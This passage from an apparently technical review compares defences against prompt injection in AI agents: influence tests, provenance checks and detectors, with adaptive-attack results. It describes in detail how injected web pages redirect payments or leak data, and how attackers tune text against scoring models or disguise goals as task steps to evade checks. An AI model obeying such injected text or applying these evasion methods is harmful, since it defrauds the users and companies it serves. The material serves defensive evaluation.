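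### When the scoring model is not the agent

In that experiment, Llama 3.1 8B both answered the questions and supplied the attention weights, so the difficulty the researchers describe, determining the answer without attracting attention, arises within one model. If the agent runs on GPT-5 and Llama does the scoring, the attacker needs GPT-5 to follow the text and Llama to assign it low attention weights. Getting GPT-5 to follow the text may do little to raise the weights Llama assigns it.

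AttnTrace worked well when Llama scored the outputs of closed models, but the attacks weren't designed to evade it. In one case study, GPT-4o-mini recommended accepting a real research paper that contained a hidden instruction to give it a positive review. With Llama as the scoring model, AttnTrace took 36 seconds to rank the passage containing the instruction first in the 18,350-word document. Whoever hid the instruction had no reason to consider how strongly Llama would attend to it.

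CausalArmor has the same gap, because by default it uses Gemma 3 12B to score actions proposed by much larger agents. Kim and colleagues cite evidence that leave-one-out scores from small models agree closely with those from models up to 30 times larger. In their own trials, the larger scoring models caught nearly all attacks.

This is good evidence about text that nobody chose with the scoring model in mind, but not about text that an attacker selected because the two models respond to it differently. A high correlation across typical texts still allows exceptions, and an attacker can search for them. Suppose the scoring model misses 1% of the texts that work on the agent. If its errors are independent, an attacker who tries 200 such texts has an 87% chance of finding at least one that it misses. Anyone can download Gemma 3 12B, so an attacker who knows that a company uses it for scoring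 can check privately which texts it misses.

Making the scoring model ignore an instruction may not be enough to evade the test. In the earlier example, the web page made the agent propose emailing the supplier list to an outside address, and the page scored 40 while the request scored 1. Even if Gemma ignores the page's instruction, the outside address appears nowhere else in the context, so Gemma will assign it a much higher probability with the page than without it. If the address has ten tokens and the page makes each one 12 times as likely, those tokens alone give the page a score of about 25, still well above the request's.

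An action that contains no words from the page lacks this trace. If the page makes the agent delete a file named in the user's request, the score attributes the file name to the request. A scoring model that ignores the page's instruction would then score the page near zero, and CausalArmor would allow the deletion. Both cases follow from how the score works, but Kim and colleagues didn't test either with text tuned against the scoring model.

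A company can close this gap by using the agent's own model for the test, as AttriGuard does when it reruns the agent. If that is impossible, the company can score each action with several models from different developers and investigate whenever any of them flags a text. The attacker then has to find text that works on the agent and evades every scoring model, though the company will also get more false alarms.

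An investigator working after the fact has another advantage over the attacker, who had to fix the wording of Marlow's page before the agent read it. If the company kept the page and the rest of the context, the investigator can score the page's influence months later with a model that the attacker could not have tested against because it didn't exist yet.

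## Actions that look like part of the user's task

An influence test can measure an effect correctly without showing whether the user allowed it. Suppose a user asks an agent to send $200 to Alice but doesn't give her account number. The agent looks the number up with a banking tool and makes the transfer. The tool's output determined the account number, but the user chose Alice. Ahad and colleagues contrast this with a transfer in which text returned by a tool changes the recipient to Mallory.

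| What happens | Recipient | Influence of the tool's output | Authorised by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user types in Alice's number | Alice | Low | Yes |
| The tool supplies Alice's number | Alice | High | Yes |
| Text from the tool redirects the payment | Mallory | High | No |

A test of causal influence groups a payment to an account number the agent legitimately looked up with a payment that an attacker redirected, but a company needs a test that groups the first payment with a transfer to an account number the user typed in.

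### How much the user hands over

Users give outside text very different amounts of control over what an agent does. In an example from He and colleagues, a user tells an agent to read a web page and email Alice if the page is in English, or Bob if it isn't. The page's language legitimately determines which of them gets the email. If an attacker wants the email to go to Carol, the page has to influence the agent in a way the user never allowed, so AttriGuard should catch it. But an attacker who prefers Alice to Bob only has to change the language of the page.

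In the extreme case, the user tells the agent to complete the to-do list in a file that an attacker can edit. The attacker can get almost anything done by adding an item. AttriGuard (He et al.) excludes full delegation of this kind from its scope, along with attacks that change only a written answer. The two exclusions removed four of AgentDojo's 96 user tasks and 62 of its 944 attack cases.

The exclusion is fair for judging the design, because a causal test gives no grounds for rejecting an influence that the user asked for. But it means AttriGuard's success rates don't apply to users who delegate in this way.

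### The attacks that got past AttriGuard

Adaptive attacks on AttriGuard succeeded in only four of 61 cases on Gemini 2.5 and six on Llama 3.3 70B. He et al. inspected all of these and found that the attacker's goal was always to make the agent open a particular website. This could pass for a step in the user's task, since opening a page is often a sensible way to look for more information. The attacker's software could therefore remove everything that resembled a command and leave only a mild hint that the site had further details. AttriGuard's rewriting then had almost nothing to weaken, so the agent opened the site in the second run too, and AttriGuard allowed the call.

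He et al. argue that AttriGuard attributes the call to the user's intent in these cases because the attacker's goal overlaps with what the task could plausibly authorise. They see this as a limit of causal attribution rather than an attribution error, since causal attribution can't verify content that the user trusts as the basis for a decision.

This is only partly right. The agent made the same call even when the text no longer told it to. But it probably wouldn't have opened that site if the text hadn't named it, so the text caused the choice of address. A test that removed the text would probably have detected this. AttriGuard's second run can't detect it, because the weakened text still contains the address.

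The definition that He and colleagues give is also stricter than their test. It classes a call as driven by outside text if the call needs influence "beyond what is warranted" by the user's task. A user would probably accept the agent following a link for background research, but not when the task is to pay a bill. A counterfactual run can't distinguish a plausible step from an authorised one, so if the user wouldn't accept the step, AttriGuard's verdict is wrong under that definition even though the second run worked as designed.

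AttriGuard's failure rate on AgentDojo is low partly because many of the benchmark's injection goals, such as sending money to a stranger, openly conflict with the user's task. He et al. caution that results against adaptive attacks depend on how closely the attacker's goal matches the task. In METAPI, by contrast, more than half of the attacks redirect an action that the task already requires, so the AgentDojo result is weak evidence of how AttriGuard would handle them.

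### Twenty-four matched cases

In an ordinary security test, the outside text, the proposed action and its authorisation can all change at once, so a change in the score could reflect any of them. Ahad and colleagues changed the source of a value and the authorisation separately. They either moved a required value from the user to a legitimate tool or replaced the authorised action with an unauthorised one of the same kind, such as a money transfer to Mallory. Their 24 cases cover four kinds of action: adding someone to a calendar event, adding a user to Slack, sending money and sending an email. The researchers supplied the finished actions for scoring, so the results don't measure how often an agent would choose such actions.

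The score here is the request's CausalArmor score minus the untrusted text's, so a lower value looks more like an attack.

| Change | Average shift, Llama 3.3 70B | Average shift, Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| The value comes from a tool instead of the user | −1.18 (down in 24 of 24 cases) | −1.01 (down in 24 of 24) |
| The action becomes unauthorised | −0.53 (down in 17 of 24) | −0.46 (down in 23 of 24) |

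On average, the harmless change moved the score about twice as far as the real violation did. It had the larger effect in 23 of 24 cases with Llama but in only 14 with Gemma.

The score worked as an influence measure. When the value moved to the tool, the request's score fell and the tool's score rose in every case. Ahad and colleagues traced 99.7% of the shift with Llama, and 96.4% with Gemma, to the value that had moved. The score also contains some information about threats, since the unauthorised actions looked more like attacks on average, but a large shift doesn't mean that anyone exceeded their authority.

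The sample is small, and the scores come from a reconstruction of CausalArmor's measure. In a check on 949 AgentDojo attacks, the reconstruction let through 3.4%. Kim and colleagues reported 0.6% for the benchmark's standard attack with the same agent model, so the two systems behave similarly but not identically. The direction of the result probably holds in the original system, because it follows almost directly from the leave-one-out formula, but the size could well differ.

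Ahad and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in ordinary work, using 29 privileged decisions from 25 harmless benchmark tasks. The user's request was the dominant influence in 75.0% of decisions where the user had supplied the required value, but in only 16.7% where the agent had to get it from a tool. These figures suggest that CausalArmor's premise, that the request dominates in harmless work, often fails when the user leaves a detail for the agent to find. The estimate is rough because the user had fully specified the value in only eight of the 29 decisions. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 16 to 94 percentage points. Runs by GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a difference in the same direction, but their intervals included zero.

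In another check, the reconstructed defence started its cleaning step in 18 of 26 harmless decisions, adding about 2.4 seconds each time. The check didn't measure whether any tasks failed as a result.

### The threshold trade-off

CausalArmor's margin τ lets an operator set how much outside influence to tolerate. Ahad and colleagues tried every threshold that could change a verdict on their cases. The table shows two settings for each scoring model, applied to 48 authorised and 48 unauthorised actions built from the 24 cases.

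| Scoring model and threshold | Authorised actions flagged | Unauthorised actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, default (τ = 0) | 30 of 48 | 36 of 48 |
| Llama, no harmless case flagged | 0 of 48 | 12 of 48 |
| Gemma, default (τ = 0) | 35 of 48 | 44 of 48 |
| Gemma, no harmless case flagged | 0 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

The default threshold flagged most of the harmless actions and most of the unauthorised ones. A threshold loose enough to pass every harmless case missed 75% of the unauthorised actions with Llama and 62.5% with Gemma.

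The supplier note shows why. Compare the attack, in which the page overrides the file's 2093, with an honest lookup, in which the file lists no number and the user sends the agent to Marlow's website for it. These probabilities are invented, and the scores cover only the account number:

| Situation | Probability of 4471 with the page | Without the page | Page's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.60 | 0.001 | 6.4 |
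| Honest lookup | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 9.2 |

The legitimate lookup scores higher because the page is the only source of the number. In the attack, the supplier file contradicts the page, which weakens the page's effect.

The request contains no account number in either situation, so its score is about 0. Without the division by length, CausalArmor therefore flags the page if the page's score exceeds −τ. At τ = −6, it flags both notes. At τ = −8, it flags the honest lookup and misses the attack. It stops flagging the lookup only when τ is about −9.2 or lower, where it also misses the attack, so no value of τ flags the attack alone.

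Scoring the whole note doesn't help, because the request then outweighs the page in both situations, and both notes pass at the default setting. If the operator loosens the test to allow honest lookups, it also allows an attacker's text that has no more influence than a lookup would.

Ahad and colleagues also tested AgentWatcher, in which a language model applies written rules to the texts that influenced an action. When the outside text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher flagged four of 24 authorised actions and 21 of 24 unauthorised ones. When the outside text contradicted the user, it flagged all 48, so it would have flagged even an agent that correctly ignored the contradiction and paid Alice.

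### Blocked actions and final outcomes

AttriGuard doesn't use a numerical threshold, but it didn't clearly separate authorised from unauthorised actions either. Ahad and colleagues ran 240 checks on each kind of action. AttriGuard blocked authorised actions in 47.1% of checks and unauthorised ones in 36.3%. The difference isn't statistically significant, since the 95% interval runs from 36 percentage points fewer blocks for unauthorised actions to 15 points more.

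The judge blocked 85% of the unauthorised calls that reached it and 66% of the authorised ones. But calls that the second run repeats exactly never reach the judge, and these made up 138 of the 240 unauthorised calls and only 70 of the authorised ones. The study doesn't establish why the second run repeated more unauthorised calls. One possible reason is that the weakened text still contained the unauthorised recipient's details, so the second run copied them too.

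AttriGuard looked more useful when Ahad and colleagues let an agent carry out whole tasks. They ran 14 tasks with AttriGuard on and off and with three kinds of outside text, repeating each combination five times. Each figure below is out of 70 runs.

| Outside text | Authorised outcome, AttriGuard off | Authorised outcome, on | Unauthorised outcome, off | Unauthorised outcome, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
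| No added text | 41 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Agrees with the user | 60 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Contradicts the user | 38 | 47 | 17 | 2 |

With contradictory text, AttriGuard cut unauthorised outcomes from 24.3% to 2.9%. The researchers had predicted that the defence would reduce authorised outcomes more in this condition than when the text agreed, but the opposite happened. Authorised outcomes rose from 38 to 47, although the rise may be due to chance. The attack text was fixed in advance, so the trial doesn't show how well AttriGuard would work against an attacker who adapted to it.

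Some of the difference is explained by what the agent did after a block. With contradictory text, AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised proposals, and in 12 of these cases the agent then did what the user had authorised. It also blocked nine authorised proposals, and the user didn't get the authorised outcome in any of those cases. A block rate alone therefore doesn't determine how many users an attacker harms or how many lose what they asked for.

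The runs also exposed a bug in the tested version of AttriGuard. After some blocks, the software skipped the check on the agent's next calls, and 18 of 168 privileged calls went ahead unchecked. Two of those calls produced the unauthorised outcome. The table shows only two unauthorised outcomes with AttriGuard on, so the bug probably accounts for both. The researchers reported the bug to the developers, and a small local fix restored the check.

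### Checking values against what the user authorised

To close the gap, a system must compare each sensitive value with a record of what the user authorised. Checking which tool the agent used isn't enough. In another experiment, Ahad and colleagues let a model repeat one privileged decision in a recorded run and then replayed the rest of the run unchanged. In 23 of 78 combinations of model and decision, the task still counted as a success although the repeated action had a different effect. The model had called the intended tool in 22 of those 23.

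A single verdict on a whole call isn't enough either. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, using the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. The page should determine only the body of the email, but in the attack it also determines the recipient. A monitor that checks only whether any part of the call came from an untrusted source gets the same result in both cases, so it must either block the legitimate email or allow the attack.

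The PACT system gives each argument (a value passed to a tool) a role. Text from a web page may fill an argument that holds content, but not one that holds a destination, a command or a password. With perfect information about the roles of arguments and the origins of their values, PACT made no errors in 17 test scenarios. When software had to infer this information for 20 real tools, it got 87.1% of roles and 77.4% of origins right. On the AgentDojo benchmark, PACT stopped every attack on the three strongest models, but their task completion fell from 46.4–59.8% to 38.1–46.4%.

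A strict rule that destinations must come from the user would also stop the agent from looking up Alice's account number. AuthGraph, the system Wang, Li and Tian (2026) present in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, instead names a permitted source for each sensitive value. A planning model receives only the user's request and the list of tools, so untrusted content can't influence the initial plan. For Alice's transfer, the plan might specify that the account number must come from the bank's contact list. AuthGraph then checks whether the number in the proposed transfer appears in what the contact list tool actually returned. A number that came from an email fails the check, even if the agent treats it as Alice's.

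On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AuthGraph reduced attack success from 40% to 1%, while task completion without an attack fell from 79% to 76%. Without the check on where values came from, 18% of attacks succeeded.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) ties each sensitive value either to the user's exact words or to a field returned by a source that the user's task permits. Ordinary code makes the comparison, and each approval covers a limited number of uses, so an attacker can't have the same payment sent twice. With Qwen3-max as the agent, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 21.2% to 0%, and task completion without an attack fell by two percentage points. But if the agent needs a step that the original plan left out, a language model decides whether to approve it. That model sees the proposed values, which an attacker may have influenced.

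For the supplier note, the company could require account numbers to come from the supplier file. If the file lists 2093 and the note gives 4471, code can reject the note without a second run of the agent. This works regardless of how the page persuaded the agent or what condition activated the text. If the file and the page both give 4471, the number passes whichever one the agent relied on, which is the right result for the payment. When the user tells the agent to use Marlow's website, the rule can name that site as the source instead, so a number from a trade directory would fail.

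The software has to locate the account number in the note before it can check it. When an agent saves a file, the number is normally somewhere in the body, which PACT would treat as content a web page may fill. The company would need to store the number in a separate field or check it when the agent makes the payment. An influence test is still useful for some harmful changes that leave no value to compare, such as the omission of a warning that nobody has confirmed the account.

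A check on values also needs something to compare them with, but users sometimes leave the choice open. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) studied agents that choose between software packages. The user asks for a package that does a certain job without naming one. The agent can't do the task if the system accepts only names the user supplied, but if the system accepts names from the catalogue, it will also accept an attacker's package listed there.

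In one attack, the publisher of a package falsely states in its description that a competing package is no longer actively developed. The description gives the agent no instructions. One model chose the attacker's package in all 90 trials and another in 66 of 90, while neither chose it in the 180 trials without the false statement. An influence check flagged every decision, including harmless ones, because package descriptions are supposed to influence the choice.

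Louck and colleagues propose checking whether a publisher is entitled to make a given claim about a given subject. A publisher may describe its own package but may not say that a competitor's package is abandoned. This check flagged all 72 descriptions that contained the false claim and only six of 645 pairs of real listings. It works without determining whether a claim is true, but it can't catch a publisher that lies about its own product.

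For the supplier note, this rule would reject Marlow's account number if it came from a trade directory but accept it from Marlow's own website. If an attacker has taken over that website, the false number passes both this check and AuthGraph's. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem for any source that an attacker has corrupted. An influence test would correctly find that the website determined the number, but that is what the user had asked for. The company could still catch the fraud by calling Marlow on a phone number it already had.

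## What the failures of injection detectors imply for influence tests

Researchers have a longer record with injection detectors than with influence tests. Often, a detector stops nearly every attack in its developers' experiments, then fails when somebody designs attacks against it. In the best-known case, *The Attacker Moves Second*, adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of twelve published defences, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026). Zhan and colleagues got past all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50%, in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025).

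Influence tests might avoid the failures of injection detectors because they measure a text's effect on the agent's output rather than how the text reads. The evidence so far supports this for some tests and goals but not for others.

### Two detectors with good published scores

*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) retested two detectors. PromptGuard is a trained text classifier. Attention Tracker checks whether the model's attention has shifted from the user's instruction to an injected one. The test texts came from seven language tasks, such as summarisation and spam detection, and from a set of multiple-choice questions.

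| Detector | Task set | AUC | Clean texts flagged | Injections missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | Language tasks | 0.92 | 89% | 0% |
| PromptGuard | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 84% | 0% |
| Attention Tracker | Language tasks | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Attention Tracker | Multiple choice | 1.00 | 0% | 69% |

AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random injected text a more suspicious score than a random clean one. An AUC of 1.00 means some threshold would separate the two groups perfectly. But a detector in use needs a threshold before anyone knows which texts are malicious, and Attention Tracker's threshold was badly placed for the multiple-choice questions.

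Influence scores have the same weakness. A leave-one-out score could rank every attacked note above every clean one and still miss most attacks at the margin the operator chose.

Jia and colleagues then attacked Attention Tracker with an automated search for text that the detector would classify as clean but that would still make the model give the attacker's answer. When the search could change only the words joining the injection to the surrounding document, the detector missed 66% of injections on the language tasks and 100% on the multiple-choice questions. When the search could also change the injected instruction, the detector missed 96% and 100%, respectively.

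Every text that evaded the detector still produced the attacker's answer, so an influence test would have had an effect to measure. This is the best support for influence tests in the detector literature, but it comes from only 50 language cases and 25 multiple-choice ones. The target was also a very small model (1.5 billion parameters), which the detector used too.

### Eight defences on Gemini

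*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger set of tests at Google DeepMind. In the main scenario, a user asks Gemini 2.0 to summarise a calendar event. The event contains text written to make the model copy the user's passport number into the event description, where the attacker can read it.

The researchers used three search methods to produce the injections. They ran each search first against the undefended model, for a static attack, and then with the defence in place, for an adaptive one. They measured success on conversations not used in the search. The table covers five of the eight defences and gives the highest success rate among the three methods.

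| Defence | How it works | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Flags text that a language model finds improbable | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | Asks Gemini whether an injection is present | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Retrieved-data classifier | A second model compares the response with the untrusted text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Paraphrasing | A second model rewords the untrusted text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
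| User-instruction classifier | A second model compares the response with the user's request only | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Two of the adaptive figures are lower than the static ones, even though the adaptive attacker knows more. Across eight defences and three search methods, this happened in eight of 24 combinations. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences give the search a poor signal, so it stalls even though stronger attacks exist. An evaluator who ran only adaptive attacks on the retrieved-data classifier would have reported a 14.8% attack success rate for a defence that static attacks defeat 68.2% of the time.

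Paraphrasing resembles the rewriting step in AttriGuard, so its failure suggests that this step might fail too. Paraphrased commands were still commands, and Gemini usually obeyed them. AttriGuard's rewriter instead turns commands into descriptions, and its output affects only the comparison run. In earlier tests on Gemini 1.5 in an email scenario, paraphrasing had cut the success rates of two of the three static attacks to 1% or less. A good result on one model version may therefore be weak evidence that a defense will work on the next.

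The user-instruction classifier did best. It never sees the untrusted text, so an attacker can influence it only by controlling what the agent writes in its proposed action. But the scenario is an easy one for it, because putting a passport number in the calendar is clearly unrelated to the user's request for a meeting summary. Shi and colleagues expect it to do worse when the attacker's goal resembles the user's, for example when the user asks the agent to forward work emails and the injection changes the address. They also didn't measure how often it blocks harmless actions.

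Google later trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks. On 1,799 prompts containing injections optimised against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. New searches for attacks against Gemini 2.5 then reached a 94.6% success rate in the calendar scenario. Shi and colleagues write that without those searches they would have wrongly concluded that the model was more robust than it is.

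### MELON and AttriGuard under the same attack

He et al. ran the same adaptive attack against two influence tests and two detectors, using 61 cases drawn at random from AgentDojo. In each case, a language model repeatedly revised the injection based on its most promising earlier attempts, a description of the defence, and a summary of the defence's behaviour, including which calls it had blocked. A case counted as lost if any attempt succeeded.

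These are the success rates on Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Defence | Type | Static attack | Up to 200 tries | Up to 500 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Trained detector | 4.92% | 52.46% | 57.38% |
| PromptArmor | Prompted detector | 0% | 29.51% | 31.15% |
| MELON | Influence test that removes the user's request | 0% | 81.97% | 90.16% |
| AttriGuard | Influence test that weakens the untrusted text | 0% | 6.56% | 6.56% |

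The static results did not indicate this order. MELON tests behaviour, yet it failed in 55 of the 61 cases at the higher limit and did much worse than either detector. Testing influence is not enough to protect a defence from an attacker who knows how it works.

On Llama 3.3 70B, attacks allowed up to 200 tries succeeded in 55.74% of cases against PIGuard, 40.98% against PromptArmor, 24.59% against MetaSecAlign (a version of the model trained to resist injections) and 9.84% against AttriGuard. He and colleagues chose AttriGuard's three strongest rivals for each model from the static results, so the Llama comparison did not include MELON.

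AttriGuard failed in four of 61 cases on Gemini, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 16% for its failure rate. The interval for PromptArmor at the same limit is about 20% to 42%, so AttriGuard's lower failure rate is unlikely to be due to chance. On Llama, AttriGuard failed in six cases, which gives an interval of about 5% to 20%. Both AttriGuard results are consistent with a true failure rate of one in seven.

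Another reason for caution is that He and colleagues, who developed AttriGuard, also ran the test. Developers know their system's weak points best, but they have less reason than a rival to keep searching after the first few hundred attempts fail.

They also ran AttriGuard at level 3, its strongest rewriting, for a larger safety margin, while their main experiments used level 2. In a trial with GPT-4.1-mini, moving from level 2 to level 3 lowered task completion without an attack from 70.6% to 67.7%. The drop is small, but the 6.56% was measured at level 3 and the main utility figures at level 2.

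Successful attacks on AttriGuard took a median of 6.5 tries, and the extra 300 tries produced no more successes. He et al. warn that the median doesn't measure how easily a defence breaks, because it covers only cases where the attack succeeded. Still, the result suggests that success depended more on the case than on the number of tries. That fits the failures they found, in which the attacker's goal could pass for a step in the user's task.

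Google's results also raise the possibility that the search stalled against AttriGuard because it received a poor signal. This seems less likely here, since the attacker saw some of the defence's internal decisions and static attacks also failed. An evaluator could check by replaying against AttriGuard all the injections that worked on the other defences.

### Independent tests

The *METAPI* tests of redirected actions also exposed weaknesses in MELON. *The Devil is in the Context* reports a gentler test, in which a generator varied 40 AgentDojo workspace cases without optimising them against any defence. No attack succeeded on the original cases. On the new versions, 20% succeeded with MELON and 17.5% with no defence, a difference of one case, so MELON gave no measurable protection. Only 2.5% succeeded against CaMeL, which plans the agent's work before the agent reads any untrusted content.

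The outside evidence on AttriGuard comes mainly from the comparison by Zhang and colleagues. They did not optimise their attacks against AttriGuard, so the comparison doesn't test AttriGuard's result under adaptive attack.

Narisetty and colleagues ran an independent adaptive test of Progent, a different kind of defence that checks each tool call against rules. A language model writes some of these rules during the task. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B as the agent, standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An adaptive attack that tried to persuade the rule-writing model to permit the harmful action succeeded 2.6% of the time.

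The researchers, who work for a security company, are cautious about this result. They used one hand-written attack template and a weak agent, and they suspect that making the harmful action look harmless to the rule-writing model also made the injection less forceful to the agent. The low rate may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence.

Progent doesn't measure influence, so the study doesn't show how AttriGuard would fare. But the suspected cause of the attack's failure matters for influence tests, because if hiding an attack generally weakens it, even an imperfect test helps a defender.

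### The argument from necessary effect

Advocates of influence tests can argue that an attack must have an effect to succeed. An attacker can disguise an injection from a detector without weakening it, as Jia and colleagues' attacks did. To evade an influence test, the attacker would apparently have to remove that effect, which would make the attack fail.

This conclusion needs four premises:

- A successful attack changes what the agent does.
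- The reference run shows how the agent would have behaved without the attack.
- The test examines the part of the output that changed.
- The test can tell this change from random variation and from changes the user wanted.

**The attack changes the agent's behaviour.** This premise is true almost by definition for all the attacker's text taken together, but it can be false for each text separately if the attacker plants redundant copies. It therefore supports testing the attacker's texts as a group, which requires knowing or guessing which texts belong together.

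MELON's result is the strongest evidence against the premise that **the reference run shows normal behaviour**. MELON's masked run leaves out the user's request, so MELON can miss text whose effect depends on that request. He and colleagues don't report how each successful attack on MELON worked, so we can't say how many of the 55 lost cases this explains. MELON's developers traced most of the misses in their own tests to goals that need only a written answer. He and colleagues excluded such goals from their AgentDojo cases, so most of the new misses must have other causes.

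An attacker can evade a comparison by changing the reference run, but the argument assumes that weakening the attack is the only way. MELON raises an alarm when the real and masked runs make similar calls, so an attacker tries to make the runs differ. AttriGuard blocks a call that disappears in the second run, so an attacker tries to make the call appear in both. Both systems include the attacker's text in the reference run in some form, which gives the attacker some control over both runs.

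A test that removes the text takes away most of the attacker's control over the reference run. The attacker can then affect that run only through another planted text or through something the agent wrote after reading the first one. The argument from necessary effect is therefore strongest for tests that remove text, as CausalArmor does with its leave-one-out scores. But these tests raise more false alarms when the user asked the agent to rely on the text.

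**A test can detect an attack only if it examines what the attack changed.** MELON and AttriGuard check only tool calls, not the agent's written answers, so they miss an attack that changes only the advice an agent gives its user. A test can also miss a change within a single action, for example when it scores a long note as a whole and the attack changed only four digits.

**The test can recognise a harmful change.** An attacker only needs to keep the attack's influence no larger than that of an honest web page the agent consulted. In the supplier example, the honest lookup scored higher than the attack.

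The argument also implies that evading an influence test makes an attack less effective, but the evidence is mixed. Narisetty and colleagues suspected such a loss, though they were testing a different kind of defence. The attacks that beat AttriGuard lost almost none of their effectiveness, since a mild hint was enough to make the agent open the attacker's website.

How much harder an influence test makes an attack probably depends on the attacker's goal. A page that makes an agent email the supplier list to a stranger has to steer the agent strongly away from its task, and a good test should detect that. A page that gives a false account number to an agent already looking for one can do so in one plain sentence. Influence tests should therefore make the first kind of attack much harder, but an attacker can often carry out the second by leaving the user's task in place and changing one of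 its details.

### What changes when the test runs later

The success rates above come from detectors and from gates that act while the agent is working. Applying them to after-the-fact tests is an inference, and those tests could be easier or harder to evade than the rates suggest.

An investigator's clearest advantage over a detector is time. AttriGuard reruns the agent only once per step because a user is waiting, but an investigator can run the agent 20 times with Marlow's page and 20 times without it. If the page raises the chance of account 4471 appearing in the note from 0.5 to 0.9, typical results would be 18 notes with 4471 when the page is present and 10 when it is absent. If the page had no effect, a gap that large would occur only about 1% of the time.

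An investigator also usually starts with a reason for suspicion, which makes each alarm more likely to be correct. Suppose 20 of 100 suspicious notes carry an attacker's influence and the test flags 5% of the harmless ones. It will raise about four false alarms and up to 20 true ones. In the earlier example of ordinary notes, the same error rate produced at least 50 false alarms for every true one. A company that routinely tests every stored note doesn't have this advantage.

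It is harder to judge how much the attacker loses by not seeing the test's verdict. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios in which an attacking model reads the defending model's responses and tries again, for up to 15 rounds. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time in the first round and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time within 15 rounds.

The longer contest gives the attacker more tries as well as feedback, so this comparison can't show how much the feedback helps. Fifteen independent tries with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once about 14% of the time without any feedback.

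An attacker targeting a real company may have to wait a long time for feedback before trying again. Whoever wrote Marlow's page learns the result only when a payment arrives or fails to arrive, about three weeks after the agent saves the note. At that rate, 200 tries in sequence against one company would take more than 11 years, though an attacker could target many companies at once.

The attacker can avoid the wait by testing on a copy. If the company uses a widely available agent and a published test, the attacker can rebuild both, try 500 versions in private and publish only the best. Google's results suggest that this works, since injections found by searching on invented conversations also worked on conversations the search had never seen. Finding a highly successful injection for the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10.

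The rehearsal will still differ from the real case. The attacker may not know what the company's supplier file contains, and can't know which test an investigator will choose next month. The drop from 92% to 18% when Google moved old injections to Gemini 2.5 shows how much less effective an attack can become when its target changes. But Google had trained the newer model against such attacks, so the drop overstates the effect of changing the target alone, and an investigator who switches to a new test might gain less.

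Running several tests makes evasion harder but increases false alarms. If each of five tests flags 5% of harmless notes and their errors are independent, about 23% of harmless notes will trigger at least one. Before looking at the notes, the investigator therefore needs to choose a rule for combining the results.

The disadvantage of testing later is that the harm may already have happened. If the test checks the saved note during the three weeks before the Marlow payment, it can still protect the money, and it has far more time than a gate would. After the payment, it can only help the company find the page responsible and any other notes the page influenced.

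### What a sound evaluation would report

Narisetty and colleagues propose a protocol for evaluating defences that control an agent's actions. It reports attack success, missed attacks, the share of useful work the agent still completes, how often the system asks the user for approval, and the added cost. An after-the-fact test needs a different procedure because the attack and the investigation happen at different times. A reasonable design would be:

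1. The attacker receives a copy of the agent, a full description of the test and a fixed number of tries, all on invented companies.
2. The attacker then submits one final page for each goal. The agent reads it while working for companies that the attacker has not seen, and the evaluators save complete records.
3. The evaluators establish the page's true effect by running the agent many times with and without it.
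4. Investigators who don't know which records contain attacks apply the test, using a threshold chosen earlier on separate records.

Repeating the first step with and without showing the attacker the test's verdicts, for the same number of tries, would measure how much this feedback helps.

The third step is necessary because a record that contains an injection may show no influence from it. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides inputs into those with no injection, those with an injection the model resists and those with an injection it follows. The system is meant to predict which injections will succeed, so that it doesn't reject documents the model could handle safely. An evaluation that counted an ignored injection as a miss would penalise an influence test for correctly reporting no influence.

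The report should calculate the miss rate only from records in which the page changed the output. It should give separate false alarm rates for clean records, for injections the agent ignored, and for honest lookups the user requested. A single average would hide large differences among these groups.

An evaluation should also report how often the attacks work with no test in place. In Narisetty and colleagues' trial, none of the workspace attacks succeeded even on the undefended agent, so a third of the environments provided no evidence about Progent. For an adaptive attack, the evaluators should report how often the page changes the output, how often a successful page evades the test, and how often both happen. Without all three figures, a reader can't tell whether the test caught the attack or the attacker weakened the attack while trying to hide it.

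Evaluations should report static and adaptive results together, since Google's static attacks sometimes did better than its adaptive ones. Counting a defence as having failed a case if either kind of attack succeeds would avoid giving it credit for disrupting the adaptive attack's search.

The number of attempts matters as much as the method. Narisetty and colleagues cite results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where attack success rose from 4.7% after one attempt to 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, success after a hundred would be about 99%. Some cases were evidently much more resistant than others, and only a breakdown by case would show which.

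Testing with one attacking model is not enough either. Jain and colleagues found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks when they pooled three attacking models as when they used the best one alone. Overall averages also hid weaknesses in specific scenarios. Attacks succeeded at similar overall rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4.

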